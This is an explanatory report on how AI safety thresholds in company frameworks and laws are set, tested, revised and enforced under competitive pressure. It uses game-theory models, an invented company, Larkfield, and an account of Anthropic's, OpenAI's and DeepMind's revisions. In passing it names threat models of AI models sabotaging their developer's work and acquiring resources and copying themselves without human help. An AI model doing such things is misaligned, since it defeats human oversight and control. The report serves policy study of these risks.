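# Enforcing AI Safety Thresholds Under Commercial and National Pressure

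## What an AI safety threshold is and what it takes to enforce one

An AI safety threshold is a limit set in advance for an AI model, together with what the developer must do when a model reaches it. These thresholds apply to the general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text and other data rather than programming each ability, so they often learn what a new model can do only by testing it. Some of those abilities could do great harm, whether a criminal uses them or the model acts without permission. Deciding on the response in advance leaves time to build protections, and it means the decision is made before anyone has a finished product to sell.

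Most thresholds appear in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers publish their limits and what they will do when a model reaches them. A few are in law. A threshold can be based on a model's capabilities, the amount of computation used to train it, or the harm expected from it.

### What a threshold measures

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human guidance, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a goal. At the level below, "High", the framework calls for protections before public release. At Critical, it calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate protections.

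In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that the model had reached Critical and that its new protections were good enough for release. It has since released the model. The news outlet Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), wrote that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

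A compute threshold is set in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI models, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger because better data or a better design can make a model more capable with no extra computation. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) placed 10^25 FLOP at the frontier at the time, where models might already be dangerous, and 10^24 below it, where a limit would be cautious but might burden harmless models. It recommended using compute as an initial test of which models deserve a closer look.

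*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view of compute, and reserves the name "risk threshold" for a limit stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. An invented example is "no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people". The likelihood and severity of harm are what people care about, but they are very hard to estimate. Under its "critical risk threshold", Meta will stop development if a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario that could end in catastrophe and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. This threshold includes no probability, and works more like a capability threshold combined with a judgement about protections.

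Meta's lack of numerical risk thresholds is typical. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that company frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically lack explicit ones. Elon Musk's xAI does publish numbers. It will release a system only if the system answers fewer than one in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test. But this limit applies to test results, and estimating the chance of an attack from them would require further argument.

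### If a model can do X

Most of these commitments take an if-then form. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) says roughly that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or development if it needs time to put them in place.

The paper's worked example concerns a model that could coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. It assumes a user with a college education, about $50,000, six months and no relevant expertise. If the model would give that user a substantial chance of success, say above 10 percent, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run a copy) where a terrorist group is highly unlikely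 to reach them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

Nobody can run that experiment for real, so testers use easier tasks, and a careful developer sets the trigger below the dangerous level of ability. People who disagree about AI can still agree to this form of commitment, because those who expect the dangerous ability next year also expect protections soon, and those who think it will never arrive expect to do little more than pay for some tests.

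### From one framework to a dozen

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September, and OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments, hosting a summit in Seoul, announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which commits each signatory to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The framework must set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company mitigates them. Signatories also promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

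Other passages are softer. The companies' approaches "may evolve" if the companies explain the changes publicly. They must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders help judge whether they keep to their frameworks, so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders are involved.

Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) could list twelve published frameworks. Six of the original sixteen signatories, among them IBM, Samsung and Mistral AI, had none on the list. METR broke the twelve down into nine elements:

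| Element | What the developer undertakes | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Names abilities that call for new protections | 9 |
| Security of weights | Guards the trained model against theft | 11 |
| Protections on release | Prevents users from misusing dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | Withholds a model until protections are ready | 9 |
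| Conditions for halting development | Stops further training until protections are ready | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Tests in a way that brings out everything the model can do | 7 |
| Timing of tests | States when and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Assigns oversight inside or outside the company | 12 |
| Updating | Provides for changing the framework | 12 |

METR counted an element as present whether the commitment was firm or vague. OpenAI's instruction to "halt further development" and a line from the chip maker NVIDIA about having mechanisms to pause development "when necessary" both count as conditions for halting. Even on this generous count, a third of the frameworks have no condition for halting development, while all twelve provide for their own revision. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies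 on safety, concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide.

### Six steps, and one invented model

Each of those gaps belongs to a different stage of enforcement. For a threshold to bind anyone, six things have to happen:

1. A developer or a legislature writes the limit down.
2. Testers measure the model against it.
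3. Someone with authority declares that the model has crossed it.
4. The developer takes the promised action.
5. An outsider can check all of this.
6. A breach costs the developer something.

Larkfield, an invented company, is developing its next model, Heron. The company has promised that if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems unaided, it will stop training until the model's weights are secure and outside testers have failed to get the model to help with an attack. A rival plans to launch a similar model in five weeks, but Larkfield's protections will take four months.

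Larkfield wrote its limit two years ago, when doing so required no sacrifice. It could have chosen softer wording. "Well-protected" is already open to argument, and a phrase like "significant assistance" would be more so. It could also publish a new version of the framework shortly before the launch. Some vagueness has honest reasons. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by saying that the understanding of these risks is still changing. The European Union's Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, limits such vagueness a little. As METR quotes it, signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

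To test Heron properly, Larkfield's testers remove its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, give it good tools and plenty of time, and have it attack ten hardened systems. It breaks into seven. If they had tested the refusing version with no tools for a single afternoon, it might have broken into only one, and Larkfield's report would have made Heron look less dangerous than it is. Honest tests also underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound, since better tools and techniques may later draw out more. And if Larkfield has promised tests only before public release, Heron could be used inside the company for months before anyone tests it.

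Somebody has to decide what a result of seven out of ten means. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results with all the other evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. A Larkfield executive with five weeks to go could call the evidence inconclusive and order another round of tests while the launch goes ahead. Sometimes more tests are the right call, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a company is stalling. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the default rule for uncertain cases. If Larkfield must act unless it can rule the ability out, doubt delays Heron's launch, whereas a rule that requires action only on proof lets the launch go ahead. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several developers added protections because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

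Suppose Larkfield does declare the limit crossed. It must now stop training Heron for four months, while its chips sit idle and its customers grow impatient, and it has ways out that look respectable. It can decide that its existing protections are sufficient. It can withhold Heron from the public but keep using it in-house. If its framework has a competitor clause, which allows it to lower its requirements when a rival proceeds without comparable ones, it can cite the rival's conduct. OpenAI has such a clause, on condition that it rigorously confirms the rival's conduct, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI's rule for halting at Critical is looser. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate protections, so the company sets the condition for resuming while it is under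 pressure to resume.

To check Larkfield's account, an outsider needs the test logs, a version of Heron that does not refuse requests, and enough time with both. Larkfield could instead pick a friendly firm, give it two days with the public version and publish a summary. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits that would prevent this. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether the company had followed its own procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were good.

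Now suppose Larkfield launches on the rival's date with half its protections, and an auditor reports it. If the only consequence is a week of bad headlines, or a fine smaller than the profit from launching on time, Larkfield could have predicted that and launched anyway.

A failure at an early step also makes the later steps less effective. If an auditor discovers that Larkfield tested only the refusing version, that is a breach only if Larkfield had promised to test differently. A regulator will struggle to punish the company for ignoring a threshold crossing that nobody declared.

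### Who can change the limit, and who can punish

How freely Larkfield can change or break the limit depends on whom it owes the commitment to. If the limit is its own promise, Larkfield can change it at any time, and outsiders can punish a breach only by criticizing the company or taking their business elsewhere. Such revisions are routine. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. The Seoul commitments are also company promises, not a treaty. Two governments announced them, but the signatories are companies and the text contains no penalty.

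On paper, a law takes both powers from the company by having a legislature set the limit and a regulator or court punish a breach. The laws passed so far still leave much to the developer. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but lets them choose the thresholds. Under such a law, Larkfield could still rewrite its limit, but it could not ignore the one it had published. Analysts for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of American state bills with rules abroad, found that the most demanding bills failed while those that mirror industry practice became law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its legal duties and kept the internal practices that go beyond them in its Preparedness Framework.

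When states agree on a limit, no government can change it for the others, though a treaty usually lets any of them leave. No regulator has authority over them, so if one cheats, the rest have to respond themselves, with sanctions or by dropping the limit too. The cheat may be a government that wants Heron launched as badly as Larkfield does. No such agreement yet binds states on AI thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds. That was a promise to work on limits, so a government that let Heron launch would not have broken it.

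## How competition rewards breaking a safety limit

Larkfield, the invented company whose rival is five weeks from launch, may believe in its safety limit and still do better by breaking it. Both companies have promised to keep the same limit, and each must now choose whether to keep or break it. The table shows why breaking it can be the better choice, with Larkfield's payoff first in each cell and its rival's second.

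| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Larkfield breaks it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

When two developers both keep the limit, both sell their models and avoid the accident the limit exists to prevent. If only one breaks it, that developer launches first and takes the other's customers. If both break it, they split the market and both risk the accident.

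Larkfield cannot see what its rival will do, but it does better by breaking the limit either way. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival breaks it. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both break the limit and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither side is reckless or wrong about the danger. Talking beforehand does not help, because each side still gains by breaking any agreement they make.

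The table also applies to governments, which compete for military and economic advantage instead of customers. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) ranks the four outcomes in the same order for two states considering a joint pause in frontier AI.

If the payoff for breaking the limit alone falls from 4 to 2, Larkfield's best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. The payoff might fall because Larkfield's largest customers would leave, or because an accident with its model Heron would probably ruin Larkfield as well. If the rival keeps the limit, Larkfield now prefers to keep it too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. If the rival breaks it, Larkfield still prefers to break it. If Larkfield thinks the rival will keep the limit with probability p, its average payoff is 3p for keeping the limit and 2p + (1 − p) for breaking it, so keeping it is better when p is above one half. No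 punishment is needed if Larkfield has assurance that the rival will probably keep the limit, and inspections could provide that assurance.

The danger of a technology can change whether competing firms are willing to stop advancing it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop, where every advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profits from advancing, each firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. In January 2026, two chief executives sounded as if they had this second preference. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable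 agreement would be very hard to get.

### What deters a breach

If the payoffs stay as they are in the first table, somebody has to make a breach costly. Keeping the limit pays when

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from breaking the limit.

In the first table, Larkfield gains 4 − 3 = 1 by breaking the limit alone. Suppose an auditor has an even chance of detecting a breach. With a penalty of 3, Larkfield can expect to lose 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so breaking the limit alone is worth 2.5, less than the 3 it gets by keeping it. With a penalty of 1, the expected loss is 0.5 and breaking the limit is worth 3.5, so Larkfield breaks it. The penalty has to be at least 2 for the expected loss to cancel the gain. With a penalty of 3, Larkfield doesn't need to trust its rival. If the rival breaks the limit, breaking it too would bring Larkfield 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it gets by keeping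 it.

No court can fine a state in this way, so the penalty is often that the other side drops the limit too. In the table, that cuts the cheat's payoff from 4 to 1, a loss of 3, so a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Gan's own numbers give almost the same result. Each state gets 2.5 from joint restraint, 3.2 from breaking out alone and 1.0 from an open race. A state that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds, but its payoff drops from 3.2 to 1.0 if the other side catches it, so a 32 percent chance of detection removes the temptation.

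Inspection can therefore deter cheating without being nearly perfect, but only if the state makes the same calculation. A state that cheats anyway, out of misjudgement or desperation, still gets away with it 68 percent of the time. If one successful violation would be catastrophic, inspectors need a much better chance of catching it.

The cheat also has to believe that the other side will respond. In the table it will, because the victim gets 1 from racing and 0 from waiting. But if a race is so dangerous that it is worth −1 to each side, the victim would rather wait. The cheat can work this out, so the threat fails to deter. Retaliation can therefore be least credible when a race is most dangerous, which is when the limit matters most. Gan finds this problem in a scenario where an all-out race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leading state's threat to restart development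 is not credible for the first six months of a pause, until safety research has made a race more survivable.

### Detection has to come in time

A penalty that arrives after the cheat has secured its prize may come too late to undo anything. If Larkfield launches Heron in breach of its limit and an auditor visits once a year, the customers may have signed long before the auditor arrives. If Larkfield published the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. The second condition is therefore about time:

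time to detect + time to respond < time until the gain is irreversible.

Between states, the right-hand side is often the breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons an agreement needs to reach the forbidden result. In Gan's main example, one state is six months ahead when both pause. If the follower secretly continues, it needs 12 months to catch up, because at first 81 percent of its progress comes from picking up the leader's advances, and it has fewer of them left to pick up as the gap closes. The leader therefore has 12 months to find out and respond.

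The time the follower needs to catch up shrinks during the pause. Both states keep installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power. The follower needs 8.6 months if it starts after a year of the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret programme would therefore be fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later, even though the visible gap between the two states had not changed. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months even if it starts on the first day.

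Shorter periods require more intensive monitoring, and eventually neither state will pay for it. In the example, this happens after about 19 months. At half the cost, monitoring stays worth paying for until about month 32 of the planned 36-month pause, and from then on a secret programme could not catch up before the scheduled restart. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The trend towards shorter periods and more intensive monitoring is more reliable, since it depends mainly on computing power continuing to grow during the pause.

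### What knowing a rival's strength does to a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that includes three things a two-by-two table leaves out: how many developers there are, how much they dislike losing, and what they know about one another.

In one model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by choosing less safety.

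Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful team is worth se, so the cut brings in εse/μ. It costs ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and would now do so with a riskier AI. The two balance at

s = μ/(en),

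or at complete safety if μ is larger than en. More teams or more enmity mean less safety.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the distance Δ between the best team and the runner-up. The best team chooses

s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety far enough to overtake. A leader that is 0.2 ahead under full enmity can afford a safety level of only 0.2, and its AI causes a disaster four times out of five.

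In the case between these two, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful. Averaging over all the possible draws gives the overall chance of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
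| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the table, going from two teams to five raises the risk sharply, and halving the enmity lowers it. Ignorance is always safest, but whether private or public knowledge comes next varies. Full public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low, as in the last row. Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own strength. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

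People seem to behave a little like these teams. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose unsafe development more readily when they were behind, and reacted to their opponent's choice in the previous round. This was a laboratory game, and a company's board might be less or more prone to such behaviour.

Later models of the race give developers a reason not to hide how capable their AI models are. Armstrong and colleagues let each team set its safety once, so no team can respond to a cheat, and information about capabilities only shows them how close the race is. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can hope that its rival will notice and stop too. When the news travels too slowly, there is an equilibrium (in which neither firm gains by changing course alone) where both race until disaster. But faster news does not always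 help, because it also reduces what each firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. If the firms only partly trust each other, faster news can therefore rule out an early joint stop, though still faster news makes one possible again.

In a second model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research moves at a steady speed g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed of 1, and a disaster can happen whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The result depends on how dangerous racing is, expressed as a single disaster rate h:

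- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If h is between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium, while pacing still is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, the firms face the assurance problem again, because the same two firms could race or pace depending on what each expects of the other. Below 0.5, the firms earn more when both race than when both pace, because they count only their own profits and ignore harm to everyone else. Such firms would not value joint restraint at 3 and a race at 1, and assurance would not help because neither wants the limit.

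In another version of the game, each new AI model stays hidden inside its firm for a fixed time before release. At moderate risk, firms keep to a safe pace only if this delay is short enough, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats in secret build a lasting lead before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using outside evaluators who can follow a company's internal research. In this version of the game, a limit that covers only public releases would miss cheating that happens before release.

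The two results are compatible if outsiders can learn whether a developer is keeping its limit without learning how strong its models are. An auditor could confirm that Larkfield has stopped training Heron while keeping the test scores private. But these two kinds of information can never be completely separated. When OpenAI made its announcement about Astra, every rival also learned roughly how good the model was at hacking.

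### Why a sincere promise can stop being worth keeping

So far, Larkfield has made a single decision with full information. In practice, a commitment to pause comes years before the pause itself, and that delay creates another problem.

Suppose a promise to stay within the safety limit is worth 5 to Larkfield if others believe it, because cautious customers sign up, good researchers join and legislators hold off. Keeping the promise will later lose Larkfield 3 in sales. The net gain of 2 is better than promising nothing, so Larkfield makes the promise and fully intends to keep it. Two years later, Heron crosses the limit. Larkfield already has the 5, since the customers have signed and the researchers have joined. It would still lose 3 by keeping the promise, but only 1, from bad press, by breaking it. Larkfield breaks the promise, even though it expected this situation when it made it.

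Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan when Larkfield makes it but not when the day comes to carry it out. This hurts Larkfield too, since anyone who foresees the breach will not believe the promise, and Larkfield never gets the 5. Larkfield would be better off if it could arrange in advance to lose more than 3 for a breach. Odysseus solved the same problem by having his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

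Concern for its reputation gives a developer some reason not to break a safety limit, because it would lose trust that it expects to need later. This deterrent is weakest at the highest thresholds, where a developer may think its next model will put it so far ahead that it will never again need the trust of its rivals or customers.

A company can also escape a safety commitment without openly breaking it, by never finding that the condition that triggers it has been met. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes the pressure inside Anthropic to avoid such a finding. He helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and led the rewriting that removed Anthropic's implied commitment to pause alone. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown, and he felt "an enormous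 amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky also argues that some promises were broken because they were bad promises. The old policy implied protection against state-backed hackers by the time certain capabilities arrived, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that in two years without a pause or something close to it. He may be right, but a company would publish much the same explanation whether it had learned something or had merely reached the point where keeping its promise was expensive. The timing of the change gives outsiders a clue, and Karnofsky himself argues that a revision at the last possible moment would send a worse signal than an earlier one.

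Under a competitor clause, Larkfield promises to keep the limit only while its rivals do, so it need never end up with the 0. That could be enough in the assurance version of the table. In the original version, Larkfield gains by breaking the limit even while its rival keeps it, and the clause doesn't remove this main temptation. The clause also depends on information that is hard to get. Karnofsky points out that a company struggles to know what protections its competitors have, or even what their models can do, especially those they use only internally. Under pressure to launch, Larkfield will be tempted to treat doubtful evidence about its rival as permission to break the limit.

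### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Karnofsky strongly believes that today's field "does not fit the 'prisoner's dilemma' model". He says some companies, which he declines to name, are not far behind the leaders and would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

That alone does not refute the model. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone sees a rival's pause as an opportunity, which is why breaking the limit is worth 4. The objection holds if those companies would also rather race than share a limit. A company in third place might value a joint limit at 2, because it would stay there, and an open race at 3, because it expects to overtake. Assurance would not work on such a rival, and threatening to race in return would backfire, because the rival wants a race. Only an outside penalty or a better offer would work. The rival's gain from breaking a joint limit is 4 − 2 = 2, so with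 an even chance of detection the penalty has to be at least 4, twice what the original table required.

Karnofsky claimed in February that some companies want to race. Since then, several leaders have spoken in favour of restraint. Amodei called in September for slower gains in capability, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026), it was unclear how far the companies would go. These statements are weak evidence that the companies want mutual restraint, because a company that hopes its rivals will slow down first would also make them. Even sincere support from a few of the most prominent companies would not disprove Karnofsky's claim, since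 others may still want to race.

Another objection is that customers may prefer careful developers, which would make keeping the limit worth more than the table shows and perhaps remove the dilemma. Anthropic built its strategy on the hope that companies would compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Such competition probably works for protections that customers can see and that cost little, such as a model that is hard to trick. A bank that buys Heron can check whether the model leaks its data, but it can't easily check whether Larkfield stopped an internal training run in March. Most of the benefit of that halt would also go to people who are not customers. Amodei now says that investing in risk prevention is not enough and that capabilities must advance more slowly so that prevention can keep up.

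Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model three labs racing from AI that automates its own engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each lab gets the full advantage of its own speed but counts only its share of the added danger. When the labs race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule makes every lab put a quarter of its computing power into safety but lets them race, the chance falls to about 54 percent. If one rule sets the pace for all of them, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. The inputs come from a pessimistic scenario and are not forecasts, but the results illustrate how safety work could improve while competition leaves most of the danger in place. A lab that slows down alone gets only part of the benefit, because its rivals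 only partly match its slowdown.

A clear leader has more freedom to keep a safety limit than any of this suggests. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can choose complete safety if its advantage is at least as large as the enmity between the teams. In Gan's model of two states, a leader six months ahead could take Larkfield's four-month halt and still be in front. Karnofsky also thinks it not totally implausible that a few developers far ahead of everyone else could slow down somewhat. OpenAI's partial halt over Astra fits this pattern, since a leading company can tolerate a few weeks of reduced work.

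Larkfield's closest rival is five weeks behind, so Larkfield cannot gain four months this way. Even a company with a real lead may not know how much time it has, because it sees only the models its rivals have released. If it underestimates its lead, it will rush for no reason. If it overestimates it, it may lose the lead that allowed it to be cautious.

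## How companies have rewritten their own limits

A company can weaken a safety limit in three ways. It can replace a promise to stop with a milder commitment, raise the threshold so that fewer models cross it, or make its duty to act depend on whether its rivals act too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all revised their safety frameworks since 2024, and between them they have used all three methods. They have also made improvements, sometimes in the same document that weakened a limit.

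### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels required for more capable models. Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it could not put the next level's protections in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, quotes the one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help prevent it.

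In October 2024, version 2.0 made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception no longer required a malicious rival or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation if it used the exception.

Other edits were smaller. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses in the policy's first year, including a round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Version 2.1, of March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below. Version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders.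 Anthropic argued that criminals were more likely to get help with a weapon by tricking a model than by having an employee steal one. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the edit in May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 protections into effect.

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. The company removed the language that implied it would pause, and separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do.

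Anthropic still promises unilaterally to keep at least its ASL-3 protections on models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The protections include filters for dangerous content in conversations, controls on who may bypass the filters, and security against theft. For models that could sabotage the company's own work, it promises to report what they can do and how it monitors them. For models that could automate AI research, it promises to pursue a list of safety goals.

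The more demanding protections became recommendations for the industry. They include security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, and a "strong argument", at each threshold, that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. The current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

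The rewrite also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap is a public list of nonbinding safety goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all of its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. Anthropic has promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if it adds little to the total risk because of rival models. If comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

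Version 3.4 of the policy, in place by 8 July 2026, also doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing alone whenever protections are not ready. Since April the policy has included a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it now adds that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. Every company has that freedom, so the statement doesn't bind Anthropic to anything.

### Thresholds that moved

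Under Anthropic's old policy, a model would have crossed the next threshold for AI research if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic would then have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining which risks such a model posed and how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

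The remaining threshold was the next one up in the old policy, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic has redefined it twice since then. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It also crosses the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to keep accelerating. If systems normally become nine times more powerful in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and better methods, doubling the pace would make them 81 times more powerful (9 × 9) in a year. This second condition is not met if other obstacles hold the overall pace steady, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

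Anthropic writes that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define. That is believable, and the higher threshold already existed. But the lowest threshold rose from automating the work of a single junior employee to replacing the entire research staff, just as the company was finding it hard to deny that a model had reached the old one.

Google DeepMind has made a similar change. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) set a threshold at a model that *could* significantly speed up AI research, for example by tripling the pace at which methods improve. In version 3.1 (2026), the corresponding threshold is a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" and has made AI progress substantially faster. Testers could look for the ability described in the first version before anyone relied on it, but they can confirm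 the acceleration described in version 3.1 only after it has begun.

A model's ability to acquire resources and keep copies of itself running without human help also no longer triggers stronger protections at three of the companies. Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint" that led to more tests in October 2024, saying that the ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not call for ASL-3 protections. In April 2025, OpenAI moved it to a list of abilities that it studies but does not yet attach thresholds to. Google DeepMind had a threshold for it in 2024 but has none in the 2026 version.

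A company should raise a threshold if it learns that an ability is less dangerous than it feared. Outsiders can judge the change only if the company explains what it learned. Williams and Freund found no explanation in Anthropic's version 3.0 for dropping nuclear and radiological weapons, or for dropping cyber operations, which the company had been assessing without a formal threshold. Less than six months later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

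Raising a threshold is also harder to notice than deleting a promise, because the wording of the promised action can stay the same. Larkfield could keep its commitment to stop training but redefine "well-protected systems" to exclude the seven that Heron broke into.

### Duties that depend on rivals

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. The clause applies if another leading developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability, in one of the areas OpenAI tracks, without protections comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the protections it requires in that area, but only if it:

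- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its protections stronger than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

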